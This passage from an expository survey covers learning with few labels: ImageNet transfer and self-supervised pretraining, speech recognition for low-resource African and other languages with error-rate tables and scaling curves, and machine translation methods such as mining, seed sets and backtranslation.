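2. They removed the final layer, which held one unit per category. The remaining layers still turned any picture into a list of 4,096 numbers.
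3. They attached a new final layer with 21 units, one for each of PASCAL's 20 categories and one for "background". It had about 86,000 weights, all starting at random.
4. A separate program proposed about 2,000 regions in each picture that might contain an object. The team stretched each region to AlexNet's input size and labelled it with an object's name if it overlapped the marked box by at least half.
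5. They continued training all the layers on these regions. The step size was 0.001, a tenth of what AlexNet had started with, so that the new examples adjusted the old filters without wiping them out.

Finally, they used the 4,096 numbers as input to a support vector machine for each category. The network replaced the hand-designed features, but the classifier was the same kind used before.

The team scored the results by mean average precision, which is high when a program finds most of the objects and raises few false alarms. On the 2007 version of the test, methods with hand-designed features scored about 34%. AlexNet's features scored 44.7% when the network had been trained only on ImageNet, and 54.2% after fine-tuning on PASCAL pictures. About half of the 20-point gain came from training the network on ImageNet, and the rest from fine-tuning it on the small PASCAL dataset.

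Zeiler and Fergus's pictures of the layers suggest why the filters transferred to new tasks. Edges, textures and parts of animals are useful for almost any photograph, and only the last layers are tied to the original categories. Researchers with very few labels often keep the old layers fixed and train only a new final layer, which has far fewer weights.

The benefit shrinks when the new task has plenty of examples of its own. The ImageNet Challenge's detection task had about 395,000 training images in 2013. Russakovsky and colleagues report that adding the classification photographs to the training data raised NEC's detection score that year from 19.6% to 20.9%, and the University of Amsterdam's in 2014 from 32.0% to 35.4%. Better methods alone had raised the Amsterdam team's score by 5.8 points in a single year.

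### Where pretraining on ImageNet stops helping

Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) asked in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* how much of the labelling this reuse required. They pretrained AlexNet on reduced versions of ImageNet and fine-tuned it on PASCAL. Halving the number of photographs, or merging the thousand categories into 127 broader ones, lowered performance by only a few points. Fine distinctions, such as that between Burmese and Siamese cats, were evidently not essential for learning useful filters. Salaudeen and Hardt similarly found that networks pretrained on their unchecked web images were about as useful for recognising other pictures as networks pretrained on ImageNet.

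*Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) questioned whether pretraining was needed. The study trained detection networks on COCO, a newer collection with more than 100,000 training pictures and many marked objects in each. Networks that started from random weights became as accurate as pretrained ones if they trained for longer, even with a tenth of the pictures. With about a thousand pictures, the pretrained networks were clearly better. Pretraining saved time when there was enough data, but it made up for missing data only when there was very little, as is usually the case for low-resource languages.

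Similarity between the old task and the new one matters too. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested ImageNet networks on photographs of the retina and on chest X-rays, where many medical groups used them routinely. With a couple of hundred thousand training images, pretraining hardly improved accuracy, and much smaller networks with random starting weights did about as well. Some of the remaining benefit came from the size of the pretrained weights, which was a good starting point for training, and not from learned features. ImageNet's categories are also poor preparation for reading scans, where doctors look for small local changes in otherwise nearly identical images.

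### Pretraining without labels

If rough labels work almost as well as careful ones for pretraining, a network may not need labels at all. In self-supervised learning, the program hides or alters part of an example, and the network has to predict what is missing or recognise what has stayed the same. The answers come from the data itself, so the supply of examples is limited only by the amount of raw data.

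Text suits this well because each word serves as the label for the words before it. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, trained a network to predict the next word in 103 million words of Wikipedia and then in unlabelled film reviews. Next they gave it new final layers and fine-tuned it to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. With 100 labelled reviews, it did as well as a network trained from scratch on about 100 times as many. That summer Ruder wrote in an essay that "NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived" (NLP is natural language processing, the study of language by computer). He was comparing this work to ImageNet's reusable networks. Nobody had to label the Wikipedia text, a step that had taken Li's group more than two years for ImageNet.

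Learning without labels took longer to work for pictures, because predicting missing pixels exactly is hard and mostly pointless. Hénaff's method had the network predict a summary of a hidden patch instead. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, made two versions of each photograph by cropping it and changing its colours. They trained the network to produce similar lists of numbers for two versions of the same photograph and different lists for different photographs. The network had to use shape and content, since position and colour were no longer reliable. The group then froze the network and trained a single layer on ImageNet's labels, which matched the accuracy of a standard network trained entirely with labels. The unsupervised network was much wider, so extra computing power partly made up for the missing labels.

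By 2025 the training photographs had changed as well. For *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues at Meta trained a network with 7 billion parameters on about 1.7 billion photographs, most of them from Instagram. The network learned to match its output for a small crop of a picture to the output of a slowly changing copy of itself for a larger crop. With the network frozen and only small additions trained on top, it led in tasks such as finding and outlining objects, and it roughly matched the best caption-trained networks at naming ImageNet's categories.

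The source network could now be trained without labels, but the training set had grown more than a thousandfold from ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. People still chose the images. Meta's team selected photographs from a pool of about 17 billion to cover a wide range of subjects, and added ImageNet's pictures without their labels.

### Which of the two works with few labels

A shared test can be small. Recht and colleagues needed 10,000 photographs to measure each model's accuracy to within about one percentage point. A test of 1,000 would be accurate to about three points. That is too coarse for the contest's last years but enough for 2012, its most important year, when AlexNet's ten-point lead would be more than five times the typical error due to chance. A language community could have its most knowledgeable speakers label 1,000 examples. It would be harder to keep the answers off the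 web, where the next model will be trained on them, and to persuade several teams to compete.

Reusing a network requires few labels for the new task but a lot of data for the original training. Photographs are plentiful, and any group with a few thousand labelled pictures can start from a network someone else has trained. Low-resource languages are short of unlabelled data as well as labels, so a network for them has to learn mainly from other languages. The results on X-rays and retinas are a reason for caution about this approach, because they show that features learned from one kind of data can be of little use on another, even when both are images.

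## Speech recognition for languages with little recorded data

Speech recognition is a good test of whether researchers can train a network on some languages and reuse it for others. Anyone with a phone can record speech, but labelling the recording is harder because someone who knows the language has to transcribe it.

### Counting errors

Researchers score a speech recogniser by its word error rate:

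word error rate = (words substituted + words dropped + words inserted) ÷ words spoken

The character error rate uses the same formula with letters and spaces in place of words. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a Meta model that had no training in German. The speaker said "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next"), and the model wrote "vas comt als nekstes", which most German readers would still understand. Three of the four words are wrong, so the word error rate is 75%. The original has 22 characters, counting spaces. The model replaced four of them and dropped two, so the character error rate is 27%.

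Inserted words count as errors, so a program that produces a stream of invented text can score above 100%.

The word error rate also penalizes some languages more than others. In Bantu languages such as Luganda and Shona, one written word can contain the subject, tense, object and verb, and a single wrong sound makes the whole word count as an error. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that got 29% of Shona words wrong but only 5% of the characters.

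### Learning from recordings without transcripts

The usual recipe since 2020 has two stages. Researchers pretrain a network on a large amount of untranscribed speech in many languages, then fine-tune it on the few transcribed hours they have in the language they want. The pretraining is self-supervised, like Hénaff's work on photographs. A widely used method is wav2vec 2.0, which Alexei Baevski and others at Facebook (now Meta) published in 2020:

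1. A small convolutional network turns the recording into a list of numbers for every 20 milliseconds.
2. A separate part of the program replaces each list with an entry from a limited stock of codes, so that similar sounds tend to get the same code.
3. The program hides stretches of ten steps, or a fifth of a second.
4. A larger network uses the surrounding sound to guess what is missing. For each hidden step it has to pick the right code from 101 candidates. The other 100 come from elsewhere in the same recording.

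If *s* measures how well a candidate matches the network's guess, then

loss = −ln (e^*s* for the right code ÷ sum of e^*s* over all 101 candidates)

This is the same loss AlexNet used, but the network chooses among 101 candidates instead of 1,000 categories, and the correct answers come from the recording itself. A network that does well at this task has learned which sounds occur in speech and how they follow one another, and much of that is common to many languages.

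For fine-tuning, researchers discard the codes and add a layer that outputs a letter, or nothing, at each step. A transcript gives the letters but not when the speaker said each one, so a method called CTC (connectionist temporal classification) adds up the probabilities of every possible timing. Transcribers therefore only have to write down the words, whereas the TIMIT recordings of the early experiments had a label for every hundredth of a second. According to *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2023), wav2vec 2.0 made it possible to build a recogniser from only ten minutes of transcribed speech.

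### The New Testament in 1,107 languages

Even ten minutes of transcribed speech was hard to find for most languages. Pratap's team at Meta found it in recordings of New Testament readings, which religious organisations had published online with the text. The text is a weak label because it was not written as a transcript of the recordings.

The chapters lasted 6.7 minutes on average and up to 43 minutes, too long for the network to process at once, so the team had to find where each verse began. They trained a model on 8,000 hours of speech in 127 languages to match sounds to text, and converted every script to Latin letters so that the model could also align languages missing from its training data. Many readers announced the chapter before starting, and the text gave numbers as digits, so the team added a wildcard symbol that could match any speech with no corresponding letters.

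They checked the result automatically too. For each recording they trained a recogniser on half of the verses, had it transcribe the other half, and threw out any verse with more than 10% character errors. This removed 1.7% of the samples. Li's group had needed tens of thousands of people to check ImageNet.

The finished collection had 44,700 hours of speech in 1,107 languages, with an average of 32 hours per language for training. The team used it to fine-tune a model called Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS). They had pretrained MMS on 491,000 hours in 1,406 languages, but 371,000 of those hours came from European Parliament events in 23 languages. To keep those recordings from dominating, the team sampled languages within each source in proportion to the square root of their hours, so a language with a hundredth of another's hours was chosen a tenth as often.

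### Where Bible readings mislead

Most of the recordings have a single reader, often a man. The team trained MMS on most of the biblical books and tested it on the Gospel of John, usually read by the same person. MMS gets about 2% of characters wrong on that test, averaged over more than 1,100 languages, but the test gives little evidence of how well it transcribes new speakers or other kinds of speech.

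Pratap and colleagues measured the effect of training on Bible readings in 18 languages for which they had other recordings. For each language, they trained one model on ten hours of Bible readings and another on ten hours from Common Voice, a collection that volunteers record for the Mozilla Foundation. They tested both on FLEURS, a set of Wikipedia sentences read aloud in 102 languages. The models trained on Bible readings had a character error rate of 12.2%, compared with 9.3% for the others. A third more errors seems acceptable in exchange for data in a thousand languages, most of which had no other data.

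The gap widens when a model's training data in every language consists only of Bible readings. Keren and colleagues trained one multilingual model on the Bible collection alone and others on several collections, leaving out the one used for testing. On FLEURS, the Bible model had a character error rate of 35.7%, against 21.0% for the model with more varied training. On Common Voice, the rates were 43.4% and 33.5%. The Bible collection included every language in these tests, so the difference came from the voices, subjects and recording conditions.

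People reading aloud are also easier to transcribe than people talking. For 13 languages, Keren's team compared a model trained on older collections, mostly clean readings, with one also trained on new recordings of spontaneous speech. On spontaneous speech, the first model had a character error rate of 39.5% and the second 11.5%. A list of "supported" languages can therefore include many in which a program would fail to transcribe an ordinary conversation.

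### Omnilingual ASR and its successors

Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, uses the same method on a larger scale. Meta pretrained networks of up to 6.5 billion parameters on 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech, then fine-tuned them on about 120,000 transcribed hours in more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no speech recogniser had covered before.

The team commissioned much of the new speech. They aimed for ten speakers per language, each spending an hour answering questions such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many acquaintances. They offered more than 1,500 questions so that people could skip any they disliked. This produced 3,350 hours of speech in 348 languages, about ten hours per language.

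Accuracy depended strongly on whether a language had at least ten hours of transcribed speech:

| Transcribed hours for training | Languages | Languages with under 10% character errors |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 249 | 236 (95%) |
| 10 to 50 | 881 | 841 (95%) |
| Fewer than 10 | 546 | 195 (36%) |

The average character error rate was 3.1% in the first group and 18.0% in the last. The middle row overstates performance because most of the languages in these tests come from the Bible collection, where the test is easy because it uses a single voice reading scripture.

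Keren's team also made a version that speakers can extend to a new language without retraining it. The user supplies up to ten short recordings with their transcripts, and the model uses them as a guide to how the language sounds and is spelled. In a test on 32 languages left out of training, its character error rate was 14.4% with ten examples, compared with 26.3% for the best model without examples.

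A community with a few hours of transcripts can get better results by fine-tuning a model on them. The team adapted their smallest model separately to 11 languages with between five and ten hours each, which took about an hour on 32 graphics chips. The character error rate fell from 10.4% to 2.9% in Upper Sorbian and from 44.3% to 18.8% in Ahlon, a language of Togo, but only from 33.5% to 32.5% in Eloyi, a language of Nigeria. The three languages had similar amounts of data, but Upper Sorbian probably benefited from being close to Polish and Czech, for which recordings are plentiful.

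*BuzzASR* (Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues, 2026) relies entirely on this kind of specialisation. It fine-tunes a separate copy of Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, for each of the 102 languages in FLEURS, using about 10 hours of speech for some and up to 100 for others. Whisper was trained on millions of hours of weakly labelled web audio and officially covers 99 languages. Fine-tuning cut the median character error rate from 15.5% to 7.6%, and the copies beat the original in 77 languages. In 27 languages they were the best open models available, even counting Omnilingual ASR. This may be partly because a single model has limited capacity for hundreds of languages, and because learning one can interfere with another.

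Singh's team also used written text, which is often less scarce than transcribed speech. Whisper has one part that processes sound and another that writes text. The team trained the writing part on at least a million word pieces of ordinary text in each language, while feeding random numbers to the rest. They also replaced Whisper's vocabulary of word pieces, which suits English but breaks most other scripts into small fragments. Errors fell more than sixfold in the ten languages that gained most, led by Amharic, Maltese and Sorani Kurdish.

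### Recording African languages

All of these models still need some transcribed speech, and several groups have set out to record large amounts of speech in African languages. Google Research and five African partners, among them Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Ghana, collected WAXAL between 2021 and 2024. They asked people to describe pictures in their own language, which gives natural, unscripted speech. The current release has about 2,340 transcribed hours in 19 languages from 5,021 speakers, and another 11,760 hours without transcripts. Paid local experts transcribed only between a tenth and a sixth of the recordings.

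For over 30% of the transcripts, a second person transcribed the same recording independently. The two versions differed in 4.8% of characters on average. A recogniser is unlikely to agree with a transcriber much better than another transcriber does, so its error rate on these languages will probably level off near that figure as training data grows.

Diack and colleagues fine-tuned three models on each language and tested them on speakers not in the training data. An earlier division of the data had put some speakers in both the training and test sets in 13 languages, and correcting this raised the word error rate by two to three percentage points. The table gives the best of the three models for some of the languages.

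| Language | Transcribed hours | Word error rate | Character error rate of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luganda | 46 | 18.9% | 3.8% |
| Malagasy | 183 | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Oromo | 220 | 26.9% | 6.6% |
| Shona | 99 | 29.0% | 5.2% |
| Amharic | 218 | 41.2% | 21.1% |
| Tigrinya | 217 | 55.6% | 28.8% |
| Ikposo | 104 | 75.7% | 25.7% |

Luganda has the best result in the collection despite having the second-smallest training set. Its model, MMS, had already been pretrained on about 400 hours of Luganda. Ikposo, spoken in Togo and Ghana, was not among the languages MMS could already transcribe. Hours of labelled speech are evidently a poor guide to accuracy unless one also knows what speech the model was pretrained on.

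The choice of network also matters. Even after training on 218 hours of Amharic recordings, Whisper got 93% of words wrong. Its vocabulary splits each letter of the Ethiopic script into fragments, and more than half of its transcripts contained broken characters. In Malagasy, the fine-tuned Whisper kept repeating the same short word. More recordings would not fix either fault, but Singh's new vocabularies deal with the first.

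Averaged over all 19 languages, the models still get at least 42% of words wrong after fine-tuning. Diack and colleagues had an AI model judge how much of the meaning survived in transcripts from one of these models, Google's Gemma 3n, and the average score was 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Native speakers of Akan and Amharic scored 99 of the transcripts and mostly agreed with the AI judge (a correlation of 0.71), but this is a small check for a claim about 19 languages. Transcripts of this quality might be good enough for finding a topic in an archive, but they would be risky for a medical record.

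African Next Voices collects many hours of speech in each of relatively few languages. Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria and Data Science Nigeria lead the project, with funding from the Gates Foundation. It aims to collect tens of thousands of hours in up to twenty of the continent's most widely spoken languages. By late 2025 it had supplied Omnilingual ASR with 7,200 hours in 13 languages, or about 550 hours per language. Over the same period, Mozilla's Common Voice used a Meta-backed fund to gather 1,940 hours in 177 languages, or about 11 hours per language.

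### What more hours buy

Whether to record 550 hours in one language or 11 in each of fifty depends on how quickly accuracy improves as recordings are added. CLEAR Global, a language-services non-profit, had partners measure this for African languages between 2024 and 2026. The fullest results are for Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, and appear in *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (Akera, Nafula and colleagues, 2025), from the Ugandan group Sunbird AI. The team started with about 1,400 hours of clear recordings of one speaker at a time, on subjects such as health and farming. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Whisper on each of eight amounts of data and tested every copy on the same 1,000 recordings.

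| Training hours | Word error rate | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.4% | 25.4% |
| 1 | 47.6% | 17.0% |
| 50 | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 10.9% | 2.8% |
| 200 | 9.8% | 2.6% |
| 500 | 8.2% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| 1,400 | 7.1% | 1.9% |

Badr Abdullah of Saarland University repeated the experiment with a smaller network, Wav2Vec2-BERT, which needed 250 hours of speech to reach the 10.9% error rate that Whisper had reached with 100. In Swahili, the smaller network's error rate was 9.7% with 200 hours and 8.8% with 400.

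CLEAR Global put all its partners' measurements together and fitted a power law. In the fitted curve, each doubling of the data cuts the word error rate by 19.2%. The steepness *b* of the learning curve follows from

2^(−*b*) = 1 − 0.192, so *b* = 0.31

Ten times as much data multiplies the error by 10^(−0.31), or 0.49. The exponent, 0.31, is almost the same as the 0.299 that the Baidu team measured for English characters without today's pretraining. Pretraining seems to have lowered the whole curve without changing its slope. The Baidu team saw the same effect when they changed a network's design.

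The error at a particular number of hours depends on both the slope and a starting level, which varies with the language and the model and can be taken from measured results. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages*, Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four pretrained models on 1 to 400 hours of speech in 13 languages, with a fixed test for each language. The curve in the table below starts from one measured value per language, and the other measurements are used to check it.

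| | 10 hours | 100 hours | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda, curve from the value at 100 hours | 22% | 10.9% | 5.4% |
| Kinyarwanda, measured (large Whisper) | not measured | 10.9% | 7.7% |
| Luganda, curve from the value at 10 hours | 48% | 24% | 12% |
| Luganda, measured (small Whisper) | 48% | 25% | not measured |
| Bemba, curve from the value at 10 hours | 44% | 22% | 11% |
| Bemba, measured (MMS) | 44% | 37% | not measured |

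With 10 hours of recordings, a speech recognizer can be expected to get between a fifth and a half of words wrong. The curve gives error rates of 11% to 24% with 100 hours and 5% to 12% with 1,000 hours.

The figures in the last column are probably too optimistic. In Kinyarwanda, each doubling beyond 100 hours cut the error by about 10%, half of what the curve predicts. Luganda stayed close to the curve up to 200 hours, where its measurements end. Bemba, from Zambia, departed from it much sooner. The Bemba recordings are of conversations, while the Afrikaans recordings in the same study are of people reading, and 50 hours of Afrikaans brought the error down to 2%. CLEAR Global presents its curve as an illustration, and the differences between languages are a good reason to treat it as one.

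Some models also level off early when given more training data, as Baidu's small speech networks did. *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that increasing the training data from 150 to 450 hours lowered the character error rate of MMS by only 0.7 percentage points across six languages. Researchers often adapt MMS by training only small added layers, called adapters. The study suggests 150 to 200 hours as a first target for models adapted in this way.

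A fixed budget is probably better spread across several languages than concentrated on one. Increasing the Kinyarwanda data from 100 hours to 1,000 lowers the error rate from 10.9% to 7.7%. The same 900 extra hours could instead take nine other languages from almost nothing to 100 hours each, and most of the improvement comes in those first 100 hours.

### Bad transcripts

The curve applies only if the added hours are as good as the first ones. Abdullah trained a model on about 140 hours of Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, and its error never fell below 25%. The same network had come close to 10% with similar amounts of Kinyarwanda and Swahili. The Kikuyu data contained recordings with no transcript and unexplained tags in the text. Some letters, such as ũ, had two different computer encodings, so one word could have two spellings that look identical on screen. With about 120 hours of noisy Fulani,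 the better of two models got 40% of words wrong.

Akera and colleagues, who had 270 hours of Kikuyu recordings, got a median error of 26%. They marked 39% of the 2,187 worst-scoring test recordings as having a noisy or unclear reference transcript. Some of these were probably good transcriptions scored against bad reference transcripts, as happened with mislabelled photographs in ImageNet's test set. However, they used simple rules to mark the recordings, and nearly half of the bad cases remained unexplained.

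Synthetic speech has not made up for missing recordings. CLEAR Global and the company Dimagi generated sentences with language models and read them out with synthetic voices. For Dholuo and Chichewa, where they needed the extra data most, the synthetic speech improved results by only about 6%, and the recognisers remained too poor for practical use. Some of the language models wrote Hausa instead of Kanuri.

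### Speakers as labellers

A community with a few hundred speakers could collect ten hours of speech by recording ten people for an hour each. But it could not use ImageNet's method of getting reliable labels, which was to ask more strangers.

Transcribing the speech is the harder part. Keren and colleagues found that many speakers of endangered languages are fluent but less at ease with the written form, or live where no device supports their script. Sometimes a typist transcribed the speech on the spot, and sometimes another person typed up handwritten notes later, and each step could introduce errors. Spelling was often inconsistent because no standard exists. The team asked other speakers to check a few samples in 206 languages, and in 20 of those languages they found recordings filed under the wrong language. Meta's project left out languages without an established writing system, for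 which recognisers are no use.

Labellers are not interchangeable. When CLEAR Global had linguists rate sentences written by AI models, the ratings sometimes depended more on the linguist than on the model. Denton and colleagues had already criticised ImageNet's majority votes for treating labellers as interchangeable. Differences between labellers partly average out across thousands of workers, but with only two or three they remain in the data.

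When a language has few speakers, they also have some bargaining power because nobody else can provide the recordings. Keren's team paid the people they recorded, but notes that some communities would rather volunteer and that payment may pressure people short of money to take part. Health workers in Nigeria already use Omnilingual ASR to transcribe Hausa in clinics. The same software could help someone monitor what Hausa speakers say. Keren and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they cannot prevent once the software is public.

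WAXAL went further on ownership, with its African partners running the collection and keeping full ownership of the recordings. However, the partners and Google released the data under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, including commercially, as long as they give credit. Under those terms, the partners gain recognition and local expertise from ownership, but they can no longer refuse a user they dislike.

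## Machine translation for languages with little written text

A translation program learns from a parallel corpus, which is a collection of sentences paired with their translations. The translations serve as labels, but each one costs far more than a click on a photograph because only someone fluent in both languages can write it. Most sentences also have many good translations, and a parallel corpus usually records just one.

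### Scoring a translation

BLEU, for many years the usual score, compares a program's output with a translation by a person. It measures the share of single words in the output that also occur in the human version, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words:

BLEU = length penalty × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the four shares, and the penalty lowers the score of output that is too short. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. If a person wrote "the dog ate the fish" and the program wrote "the dog ate a fish", the shares would be 4/5, 2/4, 1/3 and 0/2, so the sentence would score zero although it is almost right. Researchers therefore add up the counts over a whole test set before calculating the shares.

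Like the word error rate, BLEU treats a long Bantu word with one wrong letter as completely wrong. People who work on small languages now mostly use chrF++, which also has a scale up to 100 but counts shared runs of letters as well as shared words and word pairs. Both scores measure resemblance to one human translation, so a good translation in different words loses points.

### Who has text

In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020), Joshi, Santy and colleagues sorted 2,485 languages into six classes. They measured labelled data by the number of datasets in two large catalogues and unlabelled data by the number of Wikipedia articles.

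| Class | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, almost no data of either kind | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1, some unlabelled text | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
| 2, a few labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3, much unlabelled text, few labels | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Afrikaans |
| 4, much unlabelled text, more labels | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
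| 5, plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

Counting datasets is a crude measure, since a tiny dataset counts as much as a huge one, but the differences between languages are too large for that to matter much. The number of speakers explains only part of these differences. Joshi and colleagues compare two official languages, one with 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, the other with 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles.

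Self-supervised learning made up for missing labels in images and speech, but it needs unlabelled data. Joshi and colleagues point out that the 88% of languages in class 0 have virtually none, so the technique widens the gap between them and other languages.

### Fifteen million words

Before neural networks, translation programs counted how often human translators had used one phrase for another, then combined the most likely translations. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained a program of this kind and a neural one on English–Spanish corpora of different sizes. The table gives both programs' BLEU scores.

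| English words in the corpus | Phrase-based program | Neural program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

The neural program matched the older one at about 15 million words of training text, roughly twenty Bibles. With the smallest corpus, it translated a headline about a Republican plan to stop Obama's re-election into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body and self-determination. The older program left words untranslated, so its failures were obvious and less likely to mislead a reader.

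The subject of the corpus mattered as well as its size. Koehn and Knowles trained a German–English network on the Koran alone, and it translated a German film subtitle meaning "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls." Its BLEU score on subtitles was 1.0, against 25.9 for a network trained on subtitles. Most small languages could have the same problem, because their largest parallel corpus is the Bible.

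Networks now learn from many languages at once and need less text in each, but the amount still matters. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) describe Meta's translation companion to its speech recogniser for 1,600 languages. They compared translation quality with the amount of parallel text for 1,560 languages. Quality improved at about 40,000 sentence pairs, which is the Bible plus one other source, and again at a million. Of the 1,561 language varieties in their Bible test, 1,289 had between 1,000 and 40,000 pairs.

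A few languages with fewer than 1,000 pairs still did well, probably because they closely resemble a language with plenty of text. A few with more than a million did badly. Alastruey and colleagues suspect that the data was poor or very narrow, or that the model's vocabulary represents the script badly.

### FLORES, the shared test

FLORES serves as the common test set in this field, as the hidden photographs did in the ImageNet Challenge. Professional translators translated the same English sentences, taken from Wikipedia, travel guides and news, into every language in the set. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022), a Meta project, extended it from about 100 languages to 204. Because every sentence exists in every language, researchers can test a model on any pair. The project's own model covers 202 languages, which gives 202 × 201 = 40,602 translation directions.

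Researchers normally report results on a 1,012-sentence part of FLORES, so adding a language to the common test takes a couple of thousand translated sentences, including some for development. The sentences read aloud in FLEURS, a speech test, also come from FLORES, and others have extended FLORES to American Sign Language.

Its weaknesses come mostly from starting in English. English "you" doesn't show whether the speaker is addressing one person or several, or how politely, so a translator who sees only one sentence has to guess. The three kinds of text are also a narrow sample, and models may have been trained on web copies of the sentences.

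Meta's newer test, BOUQuET, tries to avoid these faults. Linguists wrote its paragraphs from scratch in eight languages other than English, covering eight kinds of text, and added notes on who is speaking to whom. By March 2026 it existed in 275 languages. Translation companies that worked only from English produced worse translations at higher cost and failed to deliver many of them. Finding labellers depends partly on asking in the right language, because in many communities the older people who speak the small language best also speak French, Spanish, Swahili or Indonesian, while the younger ones who know English are less fluent in the small language.

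### Finding translations on the web

Translations already exist on the web in large numbers, but nobody has matched them up sentence by sentence. Mining does this automatically:

1. A program splits web text into sentences and identifies the language of each.
2. A network turns every sentence into a list of numbers. Its training has taught it to give similar lists to sentences with the same meaning, whatever their language.
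3. For each sentence the program looks for the nearest lists in another language, and keeps pairs that are close enough.

Costa-jussà and colleagues built networks for 148 languages to mine pairs of sentences that are likely translations of each other. They combined these weakly labelled pairs with a small set of professional translations to train a model, NLLB-200. Its average BLEU score was 44% higher than that of the best earlier system, a relative gain equivalent to a rise from 20 to about 29. The team also changed the model's design, so the gain can't be credited to mining alone.

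Mining works worst where people need it most, because the network in step 2 must be trained on text in a language before it can match that language's sentences. Joshi and colleagues cite an earlier network that searched a set of candidates for the translations of English sentences. It picked the wrong one 7.8% of the time in Arabic and 61% of the time in Amharic, a related language with far less text.

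Even a good network can only find translations that are already online. Alastruey and colleagues mined about 100,000 sentences in some 60 languages. For languages with very little data, this raised the average chrF++ score for translation out of English from 18.3 to 18.5 and made no difference for translation into English. A few languages gained more, such as N'Ko in West Africa, which went from 13.0 to 13.7, but by 2026 mining could evidently do little more to improve translation for the smallest languages.

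### Small sets written by translators

For languages with little text on the web, the remaining way to get real sentence pairs is to pay professionals to translate text. A seed set is a small parallel corpus made this way to give a model its initial training data. The *No Language Left Behind* seed set had about 6,000 Wikipedia sentences and first appeared in 39 languages. Meta's later set, MeDLEy, has about 2,200 sentences, or 34,000 English words, in 109 languages.

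In a dataset this small, the choice of each sentence matters. MeDLEy lists 61 things that grammar can express, such as respect for the listener or making somebody else do something, and linguists wrote short paragraphs to cover them. For example, "This is Kenny" has no special form for respect in English, but a Japanese translator will add one to the name, so a model learns the form from the translation. The wording is also plain enough for people who are not professional translators. MeDLEy rates 54% of the texts in the older Wikipedia seed set as hard to translate, mainly because of technical terms, compared with 10% of its own.

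Alastruey and colleagues measured what MeDLEy adds in five African languages: Bambara, Mossi, Wolof, Yoruba and Luganda. They fine-tuned two models on it, a general language model (Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters) and a version of NLLB-200 with 3.3 billion parameters, then tested both on BOUQuET and scored the translations with chrF++.

| Model | Direction | Without the seed set | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
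| Llama | from English | 8.5 | 22.3 |
| Llama | into English | 14.5 | 23.2 |
| NLLB-200 | from English | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| NLLB-200 | into English | 39.4 | 43.4 |

Llama, which started with almost no ability in these languages, improved in both directions, and its score for translating from English more than doubled. NLLB-200, which could already translate them, improved only when translating into English. With three seed sets combined, Llama scored 28.1 from English, still below NLLB-200's score without any seed data.

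### Learning from text in one language

A seed set is mainly useful for turning untranslated text into training data. With a few thousand Wolof sentences translated into English, and many more without translations, one can train a rough Wolof-to-English model and run it on the untranslated ones. This method, called backtranslation, pairs each real Wolof sentence with a machine-made English one. The pairs then go into training an English-to-Wolof model. The translation mistakes are all in this model's English input, so the Wolof it learns to produce is genuine.

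Alastruey and colleagues did this for about 2,000 languages, using web pages and PDF files. Much of the work was discarding text. A program that identifies languages gives lower confidence scores for small ones, so the team set a separate cut-off for each language. They also represented the meanings of each sentence and its machine translation as lists of numbers, as in mining, and dropped pairs whose lists were too far apart.

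They then trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with and without the synthetic pairs and tested both on FLORES. For translation out of English, the chrF++ score rose from 17.0 to 20.8 for low-resource languages, and from 20.0 to 24.3 for those with the least data. Scores for translation into English rose by about three points. These gains are much larger than those from mining, and they required no translators' time.

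Synthetic text can't fully replace real pairs. For the languages with the least data, translation into English was best when synthetic pairs made up a fifth of the training material, and got worse beyond that. For languages with more data, it kept improving up to a share of three-quarters. Presumably the first rough model was too poor in the smallest languages for large amounts of its output to be useful. The method also can't help a language that has no text to start from.

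### One grammar book

Linguists have written both a dictionary and a grammar for more than half of the world's languages. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether a large language model could learn to translate from a grammar book. They chose Kalamang, a language of Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers that was missing from the models' training data. They put its 500-page grammar into the prompt, the text a model reads before answering, and asked for translations. The translations were far better than those made without the book, and many people concluded that the model had learned the language from the book's explanations.

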